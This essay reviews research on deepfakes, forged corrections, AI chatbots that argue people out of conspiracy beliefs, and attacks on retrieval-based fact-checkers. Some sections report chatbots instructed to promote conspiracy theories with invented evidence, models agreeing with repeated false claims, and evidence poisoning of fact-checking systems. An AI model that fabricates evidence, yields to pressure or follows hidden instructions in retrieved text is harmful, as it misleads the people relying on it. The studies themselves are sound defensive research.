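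The results from November 2022 only partly fit this prediction. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had dropped from 22% to 8%, and of the two replies, only the one that blamed opponents now worked against video. If awareness of how easily video can be faked had caused the change, the reply that anything could be false should have gained at least as much. The experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger than usual.

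The wording may also explain some of the gap. The politician responded to the video by saying that somebody had made a deepfake, but responded to the text by saying only that the story was untrue. The deepfake claim is bolder because it can be true only if someone faked the video.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, retested video in early 2024. They noted that half of the clips in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which could have made them harder to discredit. Their own 182 participants, mostly students in Germany, saw a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians giving a slurred speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk, then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

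People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read the apology. This is about one standard deviation, ten times the advantage over an apology in the American text experiment. The offences may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. An apology for an offensive remark can earn some credit, but an apology for being drunk at work confirms that the person was unfit to work that day.

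Grohmann and colleagues did not include a group in which the politician stayed silent, so the apology may have lowered the ratings more than the lie raised them. The lie did make people more likely to think the video was fake, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 0.20 of the 1.2 points. The experiment is better evidence that apologizing lowers a politician's ratings than that viewers now dismiss video whenever a politician calls it fake.

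A different problem is that many people seem to have doubted the video before anyone suggested that they should. People who read the apology had just seen one of the politicians admit that the video was genuine, yet they gave it an average rating of 4.1 on a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated" and 4 meant "undecided". Some may have paid little attention, though, and the slurred speech may have looked like a technical fault.

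### Genuine recordings that people dismissed

During the Iran war of 2026, AI-made videos spread so widely that people wrongly identified real ones as AI, including one from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, according to the Wikipedia article *Liar's dividend*. The article also cites a New York Times report of 17 March 2026 that Netanyahu had posted a "proof of life" video while AI was making people unsure what was real.

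This differs from the case Chesney and Citron had in mind, because here the person in the video wanted people to believe it. Another video does little to answer such doubts, since anyone who thinks the first was AI-made can say the same of the second. Signed accounts by reporters who have met the person are better evidence.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a leaked recording, apparently from 2024 or earlier, that the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol called AI-generated. He argued that opponents had made a deepfake from publicly available samples of the speakers' voices. Public investigations found that the recording was authentic. Most people who discussed the question in reply to him had also rejected his explanation, citing inside jokes, local jargon and the sound of the voices, which they thought AI could not produce at the time.

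Their reasoning resembles that of the engineer who found mistakes in the forged Uber report. Inside jokes are hard for a stranger to invent, so they are better evidence of authenticity than realistic sound. They are not proof, because the forger may belong to the group, and an AI tool with access to the group's messages could probably now imitate its humour.

Other copies of a recording can help too. *Deep Fakes* opens with a doctored picture of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the American constitution. The original shows her tearing up a shooting target, and because it was already widely available, fact-checkers could quickly expose the fake. Comparing copies can also help defend a genuine recording. According to The Decoder's *Trump's claim about AI manipulation shows the true risk of deepfakes*, Donald Trump said that AI had manipulated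 nearly three dozen clips, released by Democrats, in which he mispronounced names and mixed people up. Other cameras usually record the same words at a public event, but a secret recording of a private conversation has no other copy to compare it with.

Some people who call genuine footage fake are mistaken, not lying. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation in the video, and the officer who made the arrest said he had relied on his "naked eye". His announcement that the video was fake was an official undercutting correction, and it was apparently wrong.

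### A fake retraction that reduced false beliefs

People can also forge corrections. In *Fighting fake news with fake faces*, Lu tested "deepfake self-debunking", in which a fake video shows the source of a false claim retracting it. The 1,346 participants each watched one of four videos of Trump. Three were deepfakes in which he retracted false statements about windmills and wind energy, one seriously, one with cutting satire and one with friendly humour. The fourth was a genuine video of him talking about government spending.

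All three deepfakes reduced false beliefs about wind energy compared with the genuine video, but support for policies did not differ between the groups. Fact-checks of ordinary political claims similarly change beliefs more than attitudes. Among Trump's supporters, friendly humour worked better than satire. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, nearly 80% of participants recognised the video they saw as fake.

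If Trump really took back his claims, that would be some evidence against them, because people seldom contradict themselves in public without a reason. A fake retraction doesn't provide that evidence. Viewers who recognised the fake could still learn from any facts in the script. They may also have responded to Trump's face and voice despite knowing the video was fake, as some viewers of the fake bribe confession seem to have done. Testing a written version of the script would help to separate these explanations.

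The experiment also tested only retractions of false statements. To find out whether the method favours the truth, Lu would need another group to watch, for example, a respected engineer falsely retract a true statement about wind energy. A forger could use the same method to make that video, just as a chatbot can argue either for or against a falsehood.

Even a well-meant fake retraction could do harm later. If health agencies or campaigners circulate fake videos of politicians admitting errors, a politician's supporters will have a good reason to dismiss a real admission.

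### Newspapers bought for their names

A forged correction is more convincing under a trusted name, which a forger can copy or buy. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* (November 2026) describes a company run by three Australian brothers that acquired dozens of legitimate news publications, then published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names.

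The news site Futurism investigated the company and found that many of these authors had invented credentials. Some articles also contained contradictions common in unedited AI text. When Futurism asked for comment, the company deleted dozens of author profiles and articles, and it later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It kept publishing AI-generated stories under the names of real people or an "editorial team", faster than humans could plausibly have written them.

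The company's publications were real, unlike the article that imitated the Guardian's design. The company sold news, and GIJN does not describe it as a political campaign or say that it forged fact-checks. But the case shows that a publication can keep its reputation after the people who earned it are gone. A buyer with enough money can acquire that reputation, and readers who look up the publication will find a genuine history.

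### Telling a real correction from a forged one

Forged corrections would make a correction weaker evidence that a claim is false. Suppose 1,000 damaging claims about politicians are circulating, half of them true. Fact-checkers correct 300 of the 500 false claims and, by mistake, 25 of the 500 true ones. A claim with a correction is then false 92% of the time. Now suppose that politicians' allies forge corrections for another 250 of the true claims. Only 300 of the 575 claims with corrections are then false. That is 52%, compared with 50% of all the claims, so seeing a correction barely helps readers judge whether a claim is true.

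Readers who do not notice that some corrections are now forged will respond to every correction as before. If forged corrections worked as well as the fact-checks in the 2020 election trial, the net movement towards the truth would drop from 8.9 points per correction to 0.5. Forged corrections might be less persuasive than real ones, but experiments in which adding a well-known fact-checker's name made little difference give no strong reason to expect this.

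Readers therefore need a test that honest correctors can pass more easily than forgers. They could, for example, check whether the correction appears on the fact-checker's own website, since a forger can copy a logo more easily than take over a site. If nine in ten of the 250 forgeries failed this test and every real correction passed, a correction that passed would again be right 86% of the time. The test takes little effort, but it works only if the reader knows the right address and the site still belongs to the people who earned its reputation.

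Reasons that readers can check for themselves are better still, such as a link to the full speech that a misleading clip came from. Readers can seldom check a forged bank record themselves, so the bank has to confirm what its records show, through a channel that the politician doesn't control.

Schiff and colleagues found some evidence that a reply from an outsider can help. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's false denial reduced the gain in support from 0.08 standard deviations to almost nothing. But the gain was barely detectable even without the fact-check, and participants saw no competing fact-check.

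Chesney and Citron also foresaw "alibi services" that would keep a continuous record of a customer's life, which the customer could use to disprove a deepfake. An outside company would have to hold the record, because one that the customer could edit would prove little when forgery is free. The politician could then show where he was on the day of the supposed bribe, but the company would also have a record of everyone else he met.

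## Chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy beliefs

People often believe the same false claim for different reasons, but a published fact-check gives every reader the same arguments. A chatbot can respond to each person's own reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used this ability in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* to test whether evidence can change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had doubted that it could, because they thought such theories satisfy needs, such as a desire for certainty or control, that facts don't meet.

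### The method and the first results

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo model condensed the description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who gave a rating of at least 50 continued in the experiment.

The model then received the participant's reasons and rating, with an instruction to persuade the participant that the theory was unsupported. The two exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes, and the participant then rated the statement again. A comparison group talked to the model about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

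Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first of two experiments, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory with the chatbot ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. The chatbot's claims seem to have been accurate, since Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of those examined as true and none as false.

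These falls are not much larger than the 10.5 points that PolitiFact's verdicts achieved in the 2020 election trial, but they lasted far longer. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and two months, belief had not changed detectably since the end of the conversation. The election fact-checks lost about half their effect within a week. Answering people's own reasons may change more of their understanding of an event than a verdict does, or people may hear old conspiracy theories less often than campaign claims. The experiments did not include an ordinary fact-check, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

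The paper also had problems with its data. According to a 2026 notice in the journal *Science*, summarised in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data in September 2026 reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. But belief still fell by about 20% of its starting level, and the effect was still there after two months. Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the backfire study, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

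### What the conversation needs

The conversation might work because people trust a machine to be neutral, because the chatbot is friendly, or because its long replies wear people down. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by removing one feature at a time. The 1,290 participants in their first experiment started with an average belief of about 82.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
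|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| The model's task is to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told to expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The model may not use facts, evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly did worse than the original. It still called the theory false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think of the victims of the 9/11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, while the other versions made about 13.

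In a second experiment, with 903 people, the full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8, and an unrelated chat lowered it by 1.4. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, so most of the effect does not depend on the back-and-forth. If 1.4 points of each drop in the first experiment were also unrelated to the arguments, the version without facts had only about a quarter of the original's effect.

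The other versions may still have reduced the effect slightly. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect, so a friendly tone or an air of neutrality might add a few points. The ban on facts also removed several things at once, including sources, counterarguments and logic, so the experiment shows that they matter together, but not which matters most. The number of claims probably doesn't explain the effect, because the shorter replies contained a third fewer claims and worked at least as well.

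Other studies also find that the arguments matter more than who delivers them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI.

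Tailoring the message to a person's values seems to add little. In Hopkins, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 election talked to a chatbot that tailored its arguments either to their information or to their values. Both versions worked better than telling people that the theory was wrong, with no detectable difference between them. Both also fact-checked the person's claims, so the result isn't evidence that appealing to values works without facts.

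### Theories that are only days old

In the days after a shocking event, a chatbot has little to draw on, whereas it can use decades of research about the moon landing. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials run in that early period. The first took place 3 to 11 days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and involved 472 Americans who held conspiratorial views about it. The second took place 6 to 8 days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and involved 1,042 people with such views about his death.

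Some participants discussed their theory with one of Google's Gemini models for at least five rounds. Others debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions, or read a list of 15 checked facts about the event. Discussing the theory lowered belief in it by 7.0 points in the Trump trial and 7.5 in the Kirk trial, compared with the chat about pets. The reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list. The list itself therefore lowered belief by only about one point, apparently because facts do little when nobody connects them to the reader's own reasons.

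The researchers also sorted the model's sentences by the kind of argument they made. In the trial about the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the share of sentences that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about old conspiracy theories. The model more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked open questions and urged people to rely on credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that trial the model argued much as it did about old theories.

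This conflicts only slightly with *Just the Facts*. The chatbot version that failed there could not use any reasoning, so it could not have argued that a gap in the official account doesn't prove a plot. That argument is close to an undercutting correction, so it should make people less sure of the plot without making them trust another explanation. The trials found roughly this. Trust in the official explanation did not detectably rise in the Trump trial, where one hardly existed, but it rose by about 5 points in the Kirk trial.

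Where facts are available, they may still work better than urging caution. The full conversation in *Just the Facts* lowered belief by about 13 points more than an unrelated chat, nearly twice the effect in these trials, though the people, models and theories all differed. PsyPost describes an analysis by Stasielowicz of data from 28,000 people, in which challenging specific details such as dates and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. But the conversations about Trump, with fewer facts, worked about as well as those about Kirk. The model chose its own arguments in both trials, so only an experiment that assigns facts or caution at random could show how much each contributes.

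The trials give weak evidence that the conversations affected beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. Among people who had discussed their theory about the first attempt, the odds of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden were about half those among the other participants. But discussing the Kirk killing had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

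In 34 conversations the model wrongly denied that Kirk had been murdered, presumably because its training data predated his death. Leaving these conversations out barely changed the immediate results. But these errors show a danger in using a model to correct claims about new events, because it can treat the absence of an event from its training data as evidence that the event did not happen.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

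*Just the Facts* showed that claims of fact persuade people, but not that the claims have to be true to do so. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested false claims in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, first released in January. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and in most versions they allowed it to invent evidence. The false claims in the table are those the model made while promoting a theory.

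| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

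Promoting a conspiracy theory worked about as well as debunking it in the first two experiments, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made hardly any difference. Participants also thought the promoting chatbot made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. Debunking's one advantage was that it more often changed people's minds completely. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion.

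As a safeguard, the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate arguments. This removed about two-thirds of the rise in belief and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model started to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. But even accurate arguments raised belief by 4.6 points, because a model can mislead people by choosing true but suggestive statements and leaving out the context, which gives a fact-checker who examines each statement separately little to correct.

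OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had no such instruction and still mostly refused to promote the theories. Belief in them fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. All of these models have since had successors, which may refuse more or less often. The comparison is therefore mainly useful for showing that developers can build a capable model that mostly refuses such requests, and that in early 2026 most had not.

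The conversations in which the chatbot promoted conspiracy theories are also a rare test of corrections when fabricated evidence takes no effort to produce. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. The participant then learned that the AI might have lied, and confidence fell to 10% after a second conversation in which another copy of the model rebutted the false claims.

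That swing was unusually large, but the average moved in the same direction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points and left it 5.8 points below where it had started. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the damage. But people whom the chatbot had never misled, who heard only arguments against their theory, ended 12.1 points below their starting level, so those who had first heard the lies still believed about 6 points more. In the second experiment, the gap was about 10 points.

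The continued-influence effect may explain some of that gap. The second chatbot's task may also have contributed, because it was to rebut particular lies rather than make the best case against the theory. The chatbot had two advantages that fact-checkers seldom have, since it could read the whole earlier conversation, including the instruction to deceive, and nobody argued back.

People were also less readily persuaded to share false beliefs than to adopt them. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by the three models that complied raised it by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was statistically clear. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe,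 though no participant actually published a post.

### No better at spotting fakes alone

A correction that works only while people are using the chatbot leaves them exposed to the next forgery. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, first released in October 2025. In three sessions, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. The fake items were made with AI. Participants then discussed the items with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, and then judged new items without help.

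With the chatbot, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. Without it, accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, almost entirely because people took more fakes for real. Inoculation gives people practice in recognising false arguments, but this chatbot mostly supplied the right answer, so it is not surprising that people learned little from it.

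Rani and colleagues suggest that relying on AI may have weakened people's own judgement, but boredom or tiredness could also explain the decline, because no group did the sessions without the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. The firmer result is that a month of correct answers produced no lasting improvement in discernment.

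### A believer with a forged document

In the conspiracy experiments, believers described their evidence in their own words. Several experiments blocked pasting to stop people from using AI to write their answers. So nobody could give the chatbot a forged document and ask it to explain it away.

The study of news items came closest to testing fabricated evidence, because its false headlines had fabricated pictures. But the researchers first tried 55 items on their chatbot and removed the six it misjudged, so participants discussed only fakes that the chatbot could identify as false.

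Suppose a voter is 80% sure that officials rigged a local election. The full conversation in the second *Just the Facts* experiment lowered average belief from about 81% to 66%. A careful reasoner would make roughly the same change after seeing evidence that is twice as probable if the theory is false as if it is true. The table applies arguments of that strength to three versions of this voter. The second and third have an internal memo that describes the plot. The second gives the memo the weight the bank record deserved when forgery was costly (a likelihood ratio of 50), and the third gives it the weight the record deserved when forgery was free (1.25).

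| What the voter has | Belief before the conversation | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 80% | 67% |
| A memo, which the voter thinks is hard to forge | 99.5% | 99% |
| A memo, which the voter knows anyone could forge | 83% | 71% |

The arguments lower belief by 13 points without the memo, but by only half a point when the voter trusts it. The chatbot would do better to deal with the memo first. Convincing the voter that anyone could have made it would alone lower belief from 99.5% to 83%, and the other arguments would then have nearly their usual effect. The corrections of the chatbot's own lies worked by attacking the invented evidence directly, which supports this order.

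The chatbot could probably do this better with older theories. If someone forges a memo about the moon landing, the model can point to rock samples, photographs and thousands of witnesses. It would have almost no evidence to set against a forged memo about last week's local vote count. After the attempt on Trump's life, the model could argue effectively that nobody had produced evidence of a plot, but it can't say that to a voter who has just presented a memo as evidence.

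The model could look for mistakes in the memo, as the engineer did with the forged Uber report, but a careful forgery may have none, and an ordinary chatbot can't call the election office to check. It could then only explain that such memos are easy to fake, which would be just as true if this one were real. A model that wrongly denied Kirk's death might also dismiss a genuine document because the events it describes aren't in the model's training data.

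The model can also make the opposite mistake and accept the memo as real, as some models have done with fabricated scientific papers. Users can even get a model to agree with a false claim without offering any evidence. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which users kept repeating a false statement. The models agreed with it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, depending on the model. The rates might well be higher with a forged document, because it would give the model a reason to agree.

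An experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would recruit people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory, using some theories that are old and some that are only days old. Half of the participants would read a forged document that supports the theory, and the other half would read the same claim without a document. Each person would then talk with a chatbot that would either discuss something unrelated, argue against the theory without mentioning the document, argue only that such documents are unreliable, or make both arguments. Everyone would learn the truth at the end, as in the persuasion experiments.

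Another group should receive genuine documents about real but little-known misconduct, because a chatbot that talks people out of believing forgeries is useful only if it doesn't also talk them out of true beliefs. All participants should rate how likely the document is to be authentic and how likely the theory is to be true, then rate both again two months later.

With about 350 people per group, *Just the Facts* could reliably detect a difference of 4.6 points between two kinds of conversation. Measuring how much a document weakens a conversation's effect means comparing two such differences, which takes about twice as many people per group for the same precision. If the table is right, a conversation in which the chatbot ignores the document should have almost no effect on people who trust the document, while one in which the chatbot discredits it first should keep most of its effect.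 If belief in the genuine documents fell as much as belief in the fabricated ones, the chatbot would only have taught people to distrust documents in general.

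## An invented eye disease and automated fact-checkers that read the web

A chatbot that searches the web can find forged documents even if no believer supplies them. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tested whether AI systems would repeat such material. She and her colleagues invented an eye disease, bixonimania, and published research about it. The disease supposedly came from the blue light of screens and caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids.

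The team made the research easy to recognise as fake. Even the disease's name is wrong, because "mania" is a psychiatric term. After two posts on the blogging site Medium, the team put two papers on Preprints.org, which hosts work that other scientists have not yet reviewed. The first appeared on 26 April 2024. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), followed on 6 May and claimed to report a randomised trial with an "r-BS design". The lead author does not exist, and his name translates roughly as "lying loser". The papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated outright that it was made up.

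Chatbots repeated the claims anyway, as Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* in April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes some of the answers from his report. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the questions asked only about eyelids discoloured by blue light, without naming bixonimania, so a chatbot could introduce the disease to people who had never heard of it.

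Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how a model's training data shapes its answers, but the dates suggest that web search also played a part. The second paper did not exist in April, and the first had been online for less than a week by the end of the month. Developers usually take months to train and release a model, so at least some of the chatbots probably found the blog posts or the first paper by searching. They would also have found nothing that contradicted these sources, because people don't write articles denying a disease they have never heard of.

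### The paper that cited it

Scientists repeated the claim too. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. In discussing this result, the paper called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the invented research. The fake disease fit the finding, which may help explain why neither the researchers nor the reviewers looked at the source more closely.

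The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), says that three references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease, and that the editorial staff had lost confidence in the work's accuracy and origin. The authors disagreed with the decision. The retraction is an undercutting correction because it gives readers less reason to trust the measurements without saying that any of them are wrong.

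Preprints.org withdrew the second fake paper on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it and three days after *Nature* published its report. It has also taken down the first. In *Preprints in the Age of AI* (2026), the Preprints.org editorial office argued that AI systems appear to treat unreviewed and reviewed papers as equally reliable, and said it had tightened its checks on authors since 2024. But the *Cureus* paper had passed peer review, so a chatbot that ignored every unreviewed paper could still have found bixonimania in a journal.

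After the *Nature* report, several AI systems began to give corrected answers. This is weak evidence that they have become better at judging sources, because a search for bixonimania now leads to articles about the hoax. A better test would ask about a new invented disease that nobody has exposed and compare the answers with those about a real but obscure disease. If a chatbot doubted both, it would have become more suspicious but no better at telling real diseases from invented ones.

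### How an automated fact-checker works

Automated fact-checkers have the same weakness as these chatbots because they also depend on what they retrieve. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides the fact-checking process into four steps. The system first picks out a claim that is specific and important enough to check, such as "blue light causes bixonimania". It then searches a collection of documents, or the web, for relevant passages. Next, it weighs the passages and chooses a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Finally, many systems write an explanation.

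Fabricated sources enter at the second step, and the later steps can make the error more convincing. A system that retrieved only the fake papers could rate the claim "supported" and write a fluent explanation with two scientific references. Readers who judge a fact-check by its reasons, as they should, might find that explanation persuasive.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 53 kinds of attack on automated fact-checking systems and looked for published defences. An attacker can reword a claim to confuse the system, tamper with the evidence, or create claims and evidence together.

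| What the attack changes | Kinds of attack | Kinds with a published defence |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | 38 | 10 |
| The evidence | 13 | 2 |
| Both together | 2 | 1 |

The two defences against tampered evidence help when irrelevant material crowds the search results or when part of the evidence is missing, but neither deals with forged evidence for a false claim. Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which verdicts became less accurate as fabricated evidence increased, especially for claims that deserved the verdict "not enough information". Systems were most vulnerable when they found no competing evidence, and even a little evidence against the false claim gave some protection. Bixonimania was difficult on both counts, because only its inventors had written about it.

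Some systems also rely on the evidence less than their test scores suggest because they judge claims partly by their wording, which limits how much good sources can help. A model can learn, for example, that claims containing "did not" are often false in its training data. When researchers used GPT-4 to write examples without such shortcuts, one Chinese-language model's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 57.8%.

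### Five pages by one author

Counting how many sources agree is a good way to weigh evidence if the sources are independent. Suppose five web pages accuse a politician of taking a bribe, and a fact-checker starts with a 10% belief that he did. An independent site would publish the accusation with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so each page has a likelihood ratio of 3. Five independent pages together have a ratio of 3⁵, or 243, which should raise the fact-checker's belief to 96%.

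If one person wrote all five pages, the first still has a likelihood ratio of 3, but the other four add nothing, because their author would have made them agree whether or not the accusation was true. Belief in the accusation should then rise only to 25%.

Usually the checker doesn't know who wrote the pages. If c is the chance that one author produced them all, and that author is as honest as an independent site, then

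likelihood ratio = [(1 − c) × 0.6⁵ + c × 0.6] / [(1 − c) × 0.2⁵ + c × 0.2]

| Chance that one author wrote all five pages | Belief after reading them |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 100% | 25% |

More agreement can make an accusation less believable. If there is a 10% chance that one author wrote all the pages, belief should be 42% after five agreeing pages but only 27% after ten. Ten independent sites would rarely all publish the same accusation, even a true one, so complete agreement suggests a common author.

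When a page took an afternoon to write, few people would have written five to support one lie, so a checker could treat c as close to zero. An AI tool can now write all five in a minute. Getting them into a checker's collection takes more effort, but perhaps not much. An earlier study found that an attacker could put false material into several widely used datasets for less than $60.

Honest publishers can cause the same problem by copying each other. If forty news sites reprint one agency's report, a checker that finds all forty still has only one source. In both cases, the important number is how many separate people or instruments observed the event, which is much harder to count than web pages.

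### What contaminated evidence did to a fact-checker

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) measured the effects of evidence contamination, meaning fabricated or misleading material among the sources a fact-checking system retrieves. They used two sets of real claims, each with a large collection of sentences from web reports. One set has three verdicts (true, half true and false), and the other has six, from "true" to "pants on fire".

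An AI model wrote five fluent but false sentences about each claim used to train the fact-checking system. These sentences made up only 3.1% of the first collection and 7.4% of the second, but up to 35.2% of the top search results. Each was written about one specific claim, and most other sentences in a collection have nothing to do with that claim. A forger therefore only needs to produce more text than the few pages on one subject.

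The researchers scored verdicts with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that reflects both wrong and missed verdicts. In single runs, contamination reduced F1 by up to 15.2% with three verdicts and 46.9% with six. The table shows averages over five runs with the larger of two search models. GLAD is the defence Qazi and colleagues developed.

| Evidence | F1 with three verdicts | F1 with six verdicts |
|---|---|---|
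| Clean | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Contaminated | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Contaminated, with GLAD | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The six-verdict system was poor even before contamination. Choosing at random among six equally common verdicts would give an F1 of about 0.17, so contamination removed whatever skill the system had. The three-verdict system was much better and lost much less. The larger percentage loss is therefore weak evidence of how much a good checker would lose.

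The contamination was also limited to the training evidence. When Qazi and colleagues tested the system on new claims, it retrieved clean evidence. During training, it had seen true claims alongside forged evidence against them, and it may have learned to give evidence too little weight or to interpret it backwards. The study therefore measures the lasting damage from training on forged evidence, not what happens when a well-trained checker finds a forged page, which is closer to what happened with bixonimania.

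GLAD retrieves 20 sentences and discards the ten that look most suspicious. A sentence looks suspicious if its meaning differs from that of the others, or if its vocabulary is far from that of the largest group. The defence removed between 70% and 86% of the fabricated sentences, though discarding ten at random would remove about half. With six verdicts, it recovered 73% or 80% of the lost F1, depending on the search model. With three verdicts, it recovered 72% in one case and all of it in the other. It did no measurable harm when the evidence was clean, so an operator could leave it switched on.

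Two existing defences did worse overall. One, RAGDefender, caught 94% of the fabricated passages in earlier tests, where the passages were statistically odd, but only 27% to 38% of these fluent ones. In one setting, the checker was less accurate with RAGDefender than with no defence. Teaching people to spot emotive language has the same weakness, because fabricated text need not be emotive.

GLAD has a similar weakness, because it depends on most of the search results being genuine. If 12 of the 20 retrieved sentences come from one forger, the genuine ones will look like outliers, and the filter may discard them. A search for bixonimania in 2024 would have found no genuine sentences to keep. Qazi and colleagues tested GLAD against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and they say the most urgent next step is to test it against one who knows about it. They also used a small language model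 to give the verdicts. A larger one might notice contradictions between passages, but it might also follow instructions hidden in them.

To work when most of the pages it finds are forged, an automated fact-checker would need information from outside the text, such as who published a page, when, and what it was copied from. Provenance marks could supply some of this where publishers use them. Otherwise the checker has to contact someone with direct knowledge or report that it couldn't verify the claim.

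### When generated text returns as a source

Fabricated evidence can also spread without a forger's help, because AI models write articles that other models later read. Liu (2026) simulated this in *When Generated Information Returns*. (This is a different Liu from the one who led the survey of attacks.) Four AI models wrote short news articles about 12 facts, such as where NASA held a briefing. In each round, a model read several items that gave a false version of a fact and fewer that gave the true one, then wrote an article for a general audience.

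After two rounds, the simulation split into two branches. In one, each round's reading included the models' own articles from the round before. In the other, outside reports of about the same length replaced those articles. The table shows what the 96 articles in each branch contained in the fifth and last round.

| Content of the article | Outside reports only | Own articles returned |
|---|---|---|
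| States the full false claim | 85 | 92 |
| States it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorses it | 22 | 14 |
| Adopts the true version | 25 | 22 |

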